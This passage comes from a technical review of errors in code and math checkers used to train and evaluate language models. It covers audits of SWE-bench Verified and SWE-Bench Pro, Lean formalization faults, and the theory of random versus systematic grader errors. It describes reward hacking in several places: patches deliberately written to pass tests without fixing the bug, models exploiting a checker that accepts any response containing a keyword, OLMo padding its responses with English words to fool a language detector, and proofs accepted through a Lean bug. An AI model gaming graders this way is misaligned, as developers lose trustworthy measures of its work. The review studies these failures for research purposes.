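Models can pass many of those 82 tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, lists a score of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model that failed all 82 could score only about 84%, so Fable 5 passed at least 57 of them. It could have passed some by guessing names from each project's naming habits. OpenAI suspects that models remember the original fixes from their training data. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't mention, along with the software version that had introduced it.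 A test that requires an unstated name can therefore reward a model for having seen the answer.

### Successors to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249.

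In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work. They kept a rewritten task description only if another engineer, who had not seen the original, used the new text alone to write a solution that passed the tests.

| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
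| The grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | rejects correct patches |
| The tests check something the task doesn't state | 119 | 22 | rejects correct patches |
| The task contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | rejects correct patches |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | accepts incomplete patches |
| The task gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | makes the task too easy |
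| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

In one task, the instructions led two agents to report an app's name as "Sample.app", but the test expects "Sample". In another, the model must add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests cover only the error cases, so they pass a cache that never stores or finds anything.

Not all of the 480 changes were to tasks with wrong marks. In 223 cases, the engineers changed only grading files, often so that the checker ran just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. This keeps the checker from rejecting a correct patch because of an unrelated failure, whether or not that had already happened.

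Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. *Vibe Coding* reports a score of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 on the original version, and Dan and colleagues report 99.1% for the later Fable 5.1 on the new one. The models and test conditions differ, but the size of the jump suggests that many failures on the original version were grader errors.

Gupta and Joshi found that tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, a finding that fits short exercises with three tests each. Tests borrowed from a software project were written by people who already had one solution in mind, and most of the defects these audits found led the tests to reject correct work.

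### How often project tests accept wrong patches

Project tests still accept some wrong patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch that passed alongside the original fix to check for differences in behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, the tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the original fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs.

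An earlier version of Rajan's paper put the first figure at 28.6%, and Gupta and Joshi quote almost the same number. The later check showed that in three of the 14 tasks behind the 28.6% figure, the supposedly wrong patch was the real fix.

A patch that behaves differently from the original fix may still be a good solution. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if a task counts only when the difference appears in a case the problem report describes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, describes an audit of 877 accepted patches in which 260 behaved differently from the reference. The auditors examined 77 suspicious ones, judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

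These attacks show where tests can be made to accept wrong code, which happens less often with ordinary models' patches. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan also reviewed 1,344 accepted patches from the benchmark's five leading models and confirmed only 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Repairing a benchmark doesn't remove every weakness in its tests. After the 404 hours of work on SWE-Bench Pro, attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

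Rajan found higher rates of wrong patches in public training datasets, where developers had used tests to choose which of a model's attempts to keep.

| Training collection | Accepted patches compared with the reference | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

One of the wrong patches loads only 400 of the 589 language modules it should load. Language models made all of these judgments, and Rajan did not have a person check them. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith patches and put the rate at 10.1%, so the figures are rough.

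Developers also find faults after training has begun. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of training tasks and graders during a single run. Some tasks revealed their answers, and others had no problem statement.

### Tests written by language models

Writing more tests by hand is slow, so developers ask language models to do it. In Rajan's experiment, a model wrote tests intended to block known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the original fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Typical causes were wrong file paths and assertions that contradicted the function's documentation. If developers had added these tests to a checker without reviewing them, they would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

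Running each new test on the reference solution catches this kind of error, but it does not show that the test accepts other correct solutions or rejects wrong ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this on 619 tasks, each with a pool of correct and incorrect patches. In one setup, the model-written tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix for 59.29% of the tasks. They also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21% of the tasks.

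That standard is strict, since a single misjudged patch fails it. It also relies on the benchmarks' official tests to determine which patches are correct. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or tied to one implementation, but some mislabelled patches probably remain.

### Formal proofs

Proof checkers such as Lean avoid the problem of limited inputs because they verify every step of an argument. But they only verify statements in a formal language, so somebody has to translate the original problem into that language correctly.

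In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several variants and many warnings may be harmless.

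A bad translation into Lean can make a true statement impossible to prove, so a model gets no reward even if it understands the original problem. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0. The rule that a − b + b equals a therefore fails when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side comes to 3.

Other translations make a problem too easy. One exercise requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but the Lean version omits the second part. Some versions contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved. The software around the proof checker can also fail. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that made older versions of Lean report success without the usual full check.

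### Classroom failures in code checkers

Surface match is the only one of the ten classroom failures with no counterpart in a test suite. A test suite runs the program without checking its wording, so a wrong program gets credit only if its outputs match the expected ones.

Misreading is less of a problem when tests grade code, because a computer runs the program exactly as the model wrote it. The grading software can still misread the test results.

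In code grading, the grading environment can also break regardless of what the program does, a failure that isn't on the classroom list. Some of these breakdowns are intermittent, whereas most of the other failures recur every time the same program is run on the same test.

| Type | How it happens in a code checker | Error | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The grading software misreads the test results | both | a script that credited results to the wrong file and dropped some failures | Dan and colleagues |
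| Equivalent form | The output differs only in order or spacing | false negative | (9, 1) rejected for (1, 9) | constructed example |
| Unforeseen answer | Several outputs are valid, but the test stores one | false negative | (4, 6) rejected for (1, 9) | constructed example |
| Unstated demand | The tests require a detail the task doesn't mention | false negative | a helper function that had to be called `get_annotation` | OpenAI |
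| Surface match | No counterpart | none | none | none |
| Loose tolerance | The test allows too large a numerical error | false positive | a scientific map accepted with its values multiplied by 1.34 | Rajan |
| Thin tests | No test triggers the bug | false positive | a cache that never stores anything | Dan and colleagues |
| Wrong method | The outputs are right, but the algorithm is too slow | false positive | 46% of programs that pass the CodeContests tests | He and colleagues |
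| Built to score | A model writes a patch to pass the tests without solving the problem | false positive | 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted one | Rajan |
| Wrong key | The stored output is mistaken | both | 48 of 102 tests for the longest run of capitals | Zhang |
| Broken environment (new) | The test can't run properly | false negative | a test skipped for lack of a software library, then scored as failed | Dan and colleagues |

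## Random errors and errors a model can learn

Most failures of math and code checkers are systematic, but the best-known experiments on how checker errors affect training used random errors. The conclusion from several of these experiments, that checker errors do little lasting harm, may therefore not hold for real checkers.

### Where the line falls

A checker that rejects a random 30% of correct answers to the divisibility problem makes random errors, because an answer's chance of being graded incorrectly depends only on whether it is correct. A checker that rejects every decimal makes systematic errors. If 30% of the correct answers are decimals, the two checkers have the same false-negative rate. Egashira and colleagues point out that only random errors keep a constant rate during training. If the policy stops writing decimals, the systematic checker's rate falls, but the random checker's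 rate stays at 30% whatever the policy writes.

A policy can't learn from some systematic errors. Suppose a checker rejects every answer to geometry problems. This error is systematic because it depends on the problem, but the policy doesn't choose its problems. All its geometry rollouts get 0, so it learns nothing about geometry. A wrong answer key affects only a single problem, but it makes the checker accept a particular wrong answer, which the policy can produce and then repeat.

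An error may also depend on something the policy never writes. Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response that contained the word "python". A small instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero and the model learned about as well as with an accurate checker. Two other models wrote the word and learned to exploit the error. When the checker accepted such responses only half the time, these two models did not learn to exploit it.

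In another borderline case, one coin toss decides whether to reverse all the marks for a problem. Each mark still depends only on correctness and chance, so the errors are random, but errors on the same problem are not independent. Two of the best-known experiments on checker errors used this design.

### Why random errors shrink the signal

Let the true reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With random errors, a wrong answer's average mark is the false-positive rate, and a correct answer's is 1 minus the false-negative rate. One formula covers both:

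expected mark = false-positive rate + J × true reward

where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J "Youden's index." It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark from each mark. The expected mean is the false-positive rate plus J times the share of correct answers. The false-positive rate appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

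expected mark − expected mean = J × (true reward − share correct)

Random errors therefore shrink the average signal by the factor J without changing its direction, as long as J is positive.

For example, a checker with 30% false negatives and 2% false positives has a J of 0.68. The table applies it to problems that the policy solves six times out of eight. The last three rows assume a large group.

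| | Perfect checker | Checker with J = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, correct answer | 1 | 0.70 |
| Average mark, wrong answer | 0 | 0.02 |
| Group mean | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer minus mean | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Wrong answer minus mean | −0.75 | −0.51 |
| Standard deviation of the marks | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Advantage, correct answer | +0.58 | +0.34 |
| Advantage, wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.02 |

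The signal is exactly 68% of its clean size before it is divided by the standard deviation and 59% after, because the errors also make the marks more spread out. On a problem that the policy solves only one time in eight, the errors make the marks less spread out, so the signal after division is 73% of its clean size.

The division has a worse effect on problems that the policy always solves. A perfect checker gives all eight rollouts the same mark, so they cause no update. With 30% random false negatives, all eight marks agree in only about 6% of groups. The other 94% produce advantages of normal size that are due only to chance. These average out to zero over many groups but make training noisier.

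### The case for "rate, not fate"

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether checker errors only slow learning or also change where it ends up. They conclude that random errors mainly slow it, as long as J is positive.

Their argument treats each problem as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering it, some right and some wrong. It follows p, the total probability of the wrong ones, and replaces the random updates with their average, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. Correct answers have an average advantage J/s higher than wrong ones, where s is the standard deviation of the marks. This gap has more effect when the policy produces both kinds of answer often, which adds a factor of p(1 − p). Turning a change in the policy's internal scores into a change in probability adds the same factor again. With one right and one wrong way of answering, the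 result is

change in p per step = −learning rate × (J/s) × p² × (1 − p)²

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy ends up always correct. If J is zero, p stays the same on average, and if J is negative, the policy ends up always wrong. The argument requires that the policy sometimes solves the problem at the start, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

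Rad and colleagues estimate that with a J of 0.5, a policy needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Their formulas show that the delay can be much longer near the end of training. Without false negatives, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but a constant rate of random false negatives slows this to 1/t. Cutting the remaining mistakes to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times, so a run with false negatives may never catch up within a developer's fixed budget.

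To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the test results at random, separately for each rollout. Every run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
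| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the prediction that learning reverses when J changes sign. They don't show that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on the eventual outcome.

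The near-total collapse at a J of −0.1 is also larger than expected from such a weak signal. The researchers suspect that as the model got worse, it wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and marked wrong. If so, the experiment, which was meant to test random errors, also included a systematic one.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula for p offers a better explanation than the two rates of decline, to which Rad and colleagues link this result. Those rates suggest the opposite, since false negatives cause the slower decline. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, a checker that makes only false negatives marks very few answers right, so s is small and J/s is large. The early signal is about 2.3 times as strong as with only false positives, or about 1.25 times as strong in groups of eight, the size Rad and colleagues used. As accuracy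 approaches 100%, the advantage reverses.

### Learning from heavily corrupted marks

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* that a model could tolerate even more noise. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems with PPO and reversed all the marks for a random 40% of the questions, which makes both error rates 40% and J 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean training. Training failed when they reversed the marks for 50% of the questions, which makes J zero.

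Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes this tolerance less impressive. They rewarded the model for using 40 stock reasoning phrases, such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce nearly the whole gain, the test is a poor measure of how much accurate marks matter.

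Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with purely random rewards and 29.1 with accurate ones. The formula predicts no improvement from random rewards, and Llama and OLMo2 models trained with them improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved, and one suggestion is that it had seen the test problems before.

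In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises and tested it on 90 others. They set the reward as the share of tests a program passed, and randomly chose whether to reverse the results for each whole group of 16 rollouts. The scores are averages over two evaluations late in training.

| Groups reversed | J | Average share of tests passed |
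|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

The observed loss at 20% is 0.6 points, but the uncertainty range extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Plesner and colleagues therefore don't claim that 20% is a safe level.

Reversing every mark in a group is an unusually mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is 90% of the original minus 10%, or 80%, which equals J. A group whose rollouts all pass every test still produces no update, because the reversed marks are also identical.

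Errors in individual marks did more damage, although Lv and colleagues had dismissed them as too mild to count as real noise. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the marks of 10% of rollouts individually, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.863 instead of 0.884, and GLM4 9B at 0.835 instead of 0.884. They ran these noisy settings only once or twice. One likely reason is that individual errors disturb groups that should cause no update.

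The reward in the coding experiment also depended on both correctness and format. A response without a properly marked code block received a penalty of 0.25, which the noise never altered. In the runs with 50% noise, the test results carried no useful information on average, but the best scores averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues note that many early responses ran out of space before giving an answer, and that they can't separate learning to present code from learning to write it.

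### When a delay becomes a loss

Rad, Lv, Plesner and their colleagues all trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many developers use such a penalty, and it changes the outcome in the analysis by Rad and colleagues. The policy settles where the reward's pull towards correct answers balances the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. A smaller J moves that point closer to the starting model.

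For example, a policy might start at 50% accuracy, with the penalty set so that it settles at 93% with a perfect checker. With the checker from the earlier example, whose J is 0.68, the same formula gives a final accuracy of about 85%. More training can't close this gap unless the developer weakens the penalty.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained with such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered their models' accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Their setup also omitted clipping, which keeps updates small. Restoring it in a short test raised the result with random errors by about 6 points, so the errors alone may not explain the largest losses.

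The effect of grading errors also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the marks for 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weak reasoning ability and argue that such models are of little practical interest. Even so, the collapse shows that a developer can't predict from J alone whether a particular run will succeed.

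Egashira and colleagues found a similar difference between models on long sums of decimal numbers. After 500 steps with 50% random false negatives, Qwen3-1.7B solved 84.1% of the test problems, close to the 85.6% it reached with a perfect checker. OLMo3-7B solved only 80.0%, compared with 93.5% with a perfect checker. Random false positives at the same rate hurt OLMo3-7B less, and it solved 87.4%.

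That is the opposite of the pattern in the Python experiment. The difference may be because OLMo was approaching high accuracy, where false negatives do most harm according to the theory, while the Python model never solved more than about a fifth of its problems. Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit this explanation, since it did slightly worse with false positives, at 82.2%.

Random errors may not simply slow training, because their effect also depends on the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns the signal into changes to the model. Plesner and colleagues used Adam, a common optimizer that scales its steps by the recent size of the signal, so shrinking every signal by the same factor would hardly change those steps. The larger problem is that chance makes up more of each update, and J doesn't measure how well a particular model learns despite that.

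### Why the argument fails for systematic errors

The derivation of J assumes that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. Suppose instead that the checker rejects all decimals and accepts all fractions, and that decimals make up 30% of the correct answers. The average false-negative rate is still 30% and, with the same 2% of random false positives, J is still 0.68. The table shows how far the average mark for each kind of answer lies above or below the group mean, again on problems the policy solves six times out of eight.

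| Answer | Random rejections | Rejects every decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fraction | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| Correct decimal | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Wrong answer | −0.51 | −0.51 |

The correct answers still average +0.17, but training now makes fractions more likely and decimals less likely. It discourages a correct decimal slightly more than a wrong answer, because the checker occasionally accepts a wrong answer but never accepts a decimal. J describes only the average correct answer, so it doesn't capture this difference between fractions and decimals.

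Rejecting correct answers written as decimals can also change which method survives training. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, training with a perfect checker gradually concentrates on whichever correct method was most common at the start, so a narrower range of methods doesn't by itself show that the checker is faulty. But if the most common method usually ends in a decimal, this checker marks it wrong, and a less common method replaces it.

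The error rates also change as the policy learns. If the share of correct answers written as decimals falls from 30% to 3%, the false-negative rate falls with it and J rises from 0.68 to 0.95, even though the checker hasn't changed.

False positives can lower J. Suppose the checker accepts any response containing a particular word, and this accounts for the 2% of wrong answers it accepts. A wrong answer with that word gets the same reward as a correct fraction. If the word spreads to every response, the checker accepts everything, J falls to zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted answers close to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.

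Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, and they say that J at each moment gives the direction of learning at that moment. This covers a changing average error rate, but not a checker that treats two equally correct answers differently. A developer who measures J before training can't tell from it which answers the policy will learn to produce or avoid.

Real checkers also tend to fail repeatedly on the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a second study by Xin, which found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight rollouts for the same problem. Independent errors would give a correlation of about 0. Some of the correlation may reflect how hard the problems were.

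When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test runner with language models that predicted whether each test would pass, the outcome depended heavily on the judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the marks the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results. They ran each setup only once, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which errors caused the decline.

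## Training when correct answers are systematically rejected

A checker that always rejects a particular notation pushes the policy towards notations the checker accepts. Whether the policy loses accuracy depends on what else changes along with the notation.

### What the update does to a rejected form

Some made-up groups of eight rollouts show how this works. In each, the checker accepts correct fractions but rejects every decimal and every wrong answer.

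Suppose four rollouts give the correct answer as a fraction, two give it as a decimal and two are wrong. If the checker rewards only the fractions, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each fraction gets an advantage of +1, and each correct decimal gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. The policy is, in Xin's words, "penalised for behaviour it should be rewarded for". The update favours fractions, but it also still favours correct answers, because the six correct answers average +0.33 and the wrong ones average −1. That gap of 1.33 would have been 2.31 with an accurate checker.

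If all six correct answers are decimals, every rollout gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns neither to avoid decimals nor to write fractions. If one of the eight rollouts gave a correct fraction, it would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others would each get −0.38. The policy can therefore switch to fractions quickly, but only if it already writes them occasionally.

Rejecting correct answers for their notation does more harm when the notation is tied to a particular solution method. Suppose the policy has two ways of solving a hard probability problem. A shortcut formula gives a fraction and is right one time in four. Listing all the cases and dividing gives a decimal and is right three times in four. The group contains four rollouts of each method.

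| | Shortcut, ending in a fraction | Listing cases, ending in a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average advantage, accurate checker | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Average advantage, checker that rejects decimals | +0.38 | −0.38 |

The only reward goes to the shortcut, so training makes the worse method more likely.

A checker may reject only some of the correct decimals. If it rejects a share f of them, the update favours decimals only when

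accuracy of decimal answers × (1 − f) > accuracy of fraction answers

With accuracies of 75% for decimals and 25% for fractions, training still favors decimals as long as f, the share of correct decimals rejected, is below two thirds. If the accuracies are 80% and 75%, rejecting just over 6% of correct decimals makes training favor fractions, but switching lowers accuracy by only five points. In general, when rejections cause the policy to switch forms, the loss in accuracy is at most f times the accuracy of the rejected form, so the policy can end up with a much less accurate method only if the checker rejects a large share of the better method's correct answers.

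The policy can also recover by listing the cases and then converting the decimal to a fraction. These rollouts would be right three times in four, and the checker would accept the correct ones, so training would favour them over both of the original habits. The loss lasts only if the policy rarely tries this combination or has mostly stopped listing cases by the time it does.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that false negatives remove learning signal rather than reward wrong behaviour. This is true of each grade, because no wrong answer earns a reward. But if a checker consistently rejects correct answers that use one method, training can still shift the policy toward a worse method.

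### A formatting rule in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic rejection on their arithmetic task, in which models add and subtract three to six long decimals, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. The prompt asked for the final answer in a box.

The researchers made two versions of the checker that rejected correct answers based on whether the response contained `\[`, the LaTeX code that starts a formula on its own line. One version rejected every correct answer if the response contained the code, and the other did so if it didn't. They chose this code because it was common in responses from models trained with an accurate checker. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the models solved on a single attempt, averaged over 16 attempts.

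| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects responses with the code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects responses without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Three of the four runs with a formatting rule finished within half a point of training with an accurate checker. The models improved more slowly at first, while they were changing how they formatted their answers. After that, the checker rejected few correct answers, and the models learned almost as usual. Egashira and colleagues call this delayed training. They saw it again with an instruction-tuned Qwen model and with two variants of the training algorithm.

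In all four runs, the formatting rule cost less accuracy than random rejection, which a policy can't learn to avoid.

When OLMo had to use the code, it did not catch up with accurate training within 500 steps and finished 8.9 points below it. It may have run out of time, because the training schedule made the updates smaller towards the end of the run. A policy that spends its early steps on layout then has to learn much of its arithmetic from small updates. The researchers also trained a larger model, OLMo3-32B, for only 250 steps because of limited resources. The gap between accurate training and the delayed runs was wider for that model, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

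The task also makes recovery fairly easy, especially for Qwen. Before training, Qwen solved 86.2% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, and training with accurate grading raised this only to 91.0%. Most of its improvement came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reliability than about learning new mathematics. OLMo had more to learn, since its figure rose from 75.8% to 96.2%.

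### When the checker rejects English

Egashira and colleagues also tried a much harsher rule, in which the checker rejected every correct answer that a language-identification program classified as English. Both models normally answered in English, so at first the checker rejected almost everything and gave almost no training signal.

Even so, both models learned to do the task. In a group of four, a single accepted rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so a few accepted rollouts were enough to start changing the models' behavior. The false-negative rate then fell quickly. Accuracy rose later than it had with the formatting rules, because the models had to learn to satisfy the language rule before they could learn much arithmetic.

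Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repeated English words to its responses, which led the program to misidentify the language. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn a reward, and neither gave up arithmetic to satisfy the checker. Qwen's change would be awkward for a user who had asked in English, and OLMo's made its responses worse in any language. OLMo's change also shows that a policy adapts to what the program measures, which may differ from the rule its designer intended.

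Such changes don't help if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, as in the earlier geometry example. Egashira and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that training on that subject can at best plateau. The policy might still improve at the subject if skills it learns in other subjects carry over.

### Training with a real checker's mistakes

A real checker rejects answers for dozens of different reasons. Xu and colleagues audited the rejections of one rule-based checker, the Prime Verifier, and also used it to train models. They chose 5,000 hard problems on which correct answers had been rejected and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them, with no separate reward for format. For comparison, they repeated the training with TinyV, a small judging model that re-examined every rejection and could overturn it.

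| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, rejections repaired | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rejections repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

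The models trained with the mistaken rejections corrected learned faster and finished 2.6 and 2.8 points higher on average. Without HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues collected because the answers are hard to check with rules, the difference shrinks to 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the 1.6 points comes from the AMC, another American mathematics competition. The AMC scores imply a test of 83 questions, so the gain there is four questions.

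The choice of grader makes these numbers harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues used a language model to grade HardVerify-Math but Prime Verifier to grade the other three tests. Of the HardVerify-Math questions, 115 come from the Olympiad collection, yet on that collection as a whole one model gained 0.75 points and the other lost 1.04. Prime Verifier may have missed real improvement there by rejecting the new correct answers. The HardVerify-Math scores may also be too high, because TinyV learned from the judgments of language models and may accept some of the same near misses as the one that graded that test. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. The rejections probably lowered the final level, but by an uncertain amount.

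Xu and colleagues also had language models regrade the rollouts from training with Prime Verifier alone. Early in training, the checker accepted no rollouts for 50% of the problems, but only 35% of the problems had no correct rollout. For the other 15%, the policy had solved the problem at least once and learned nothing from it. The policy could probably only just solve many of these problems, so one accepted rollout would have had a large advantage. Over all of training, about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected.

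The difference in the number of usable problems shrank later in training. This could have happened because the models were learning the answer forms that the checker accepted, or because they were producing more correct answers, some of which it accepted.

By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that these shares rose because the models were exploring more varied formats. But the shares are running totals and can't fall, so their rise is weak evidence that rejections were becoming more common.

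They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that false negatives make each update change the policy less. This supports the claim that false negatives slow learning, but it doesn't show that the final policy will be less accurate.

A developer could avoid many false negatives by training only on problems with simple answers. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems whose answers are mostly plain numbers. The resulting models scored 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on hard-to-check problems with the faulty checker. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model can still learn a good deal from problems whose correct answers the checker often rejects.

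### Learning to add a box

The clearest example of a policy adapting to a real math checker involves the answer box. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with two checkers: the rule-based Math-Verify, and xVerify, a language model they had trained to compare answers. They then hand-graded the trained models' answers on seven tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
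|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| With Math-Verify | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| With xVerify | 73.0% | 61.2% |

The models trained with xVerify were more accurate early on, and their accuracy levelled off in fewer steps. Chen and colleagues report that Math-Verify led models to append a box consistently, which they call reward hacking. The term is misleading, because a box earns no reward unless the checker also accepts the answer inside it. The models were learning to conform to a format, and both became more accurate as they learned it.

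Training with Math-Verify instead of xVerify lowered accuracy much less than Math-Verify's mistakes on a fixed set of responses would have suggested. Chen and colleagues tested Math-Verify on responses that other models had written to varied prompts, only some of which restricted the answer's format. It accepted none of the correct answers to classification questions, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 5.88% on multiple-choice questions. Yet after training with Math-Verify, Qwen2.5-7B solved 52.0% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, compared with 40.4% before training and 53.6% after training with xVerify.

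A likely explanation is that Math-Verify rejected many responses in the fixed set because it couldn't find the answer, a problem a policy can avoid by putting its answer in a box. Skills learned from math problems may also have carried over to the multiple-choice questions. In either case, the false-negative rate measured on other models' responses poorly predicted how much the policy would lose.

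### Why some rejections cost more than others

Egashira and colleagues found mostly delays, while Xu and colleagues found a lower final score. A smaller training budget doesn't obviously explain the difference. The runs that Xu and colleagues analysed in detail made 12 passes through 5,000 problems in batches of 128, which is about 470 steps, close to the 500 in the arithmetic task. They also used four times as many rollouts per step. But competition problems are harder than arithmetic, so the same number of steps may leave a policy further from its final level.

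A more important difference is whether the policy can find a form that the checker accepts. The rules in the arithmetic task were the same for every problem, and the models could satisfy them without changing how they did the sum. The same is true of adding a box. But many of the rejections that Xu and colleagues found depend on the wording of a particular answer key. A model that answers "odd" when the key is "Any odd number of participants" can't learn a general rule from that rejection, because the next key may be a single word.

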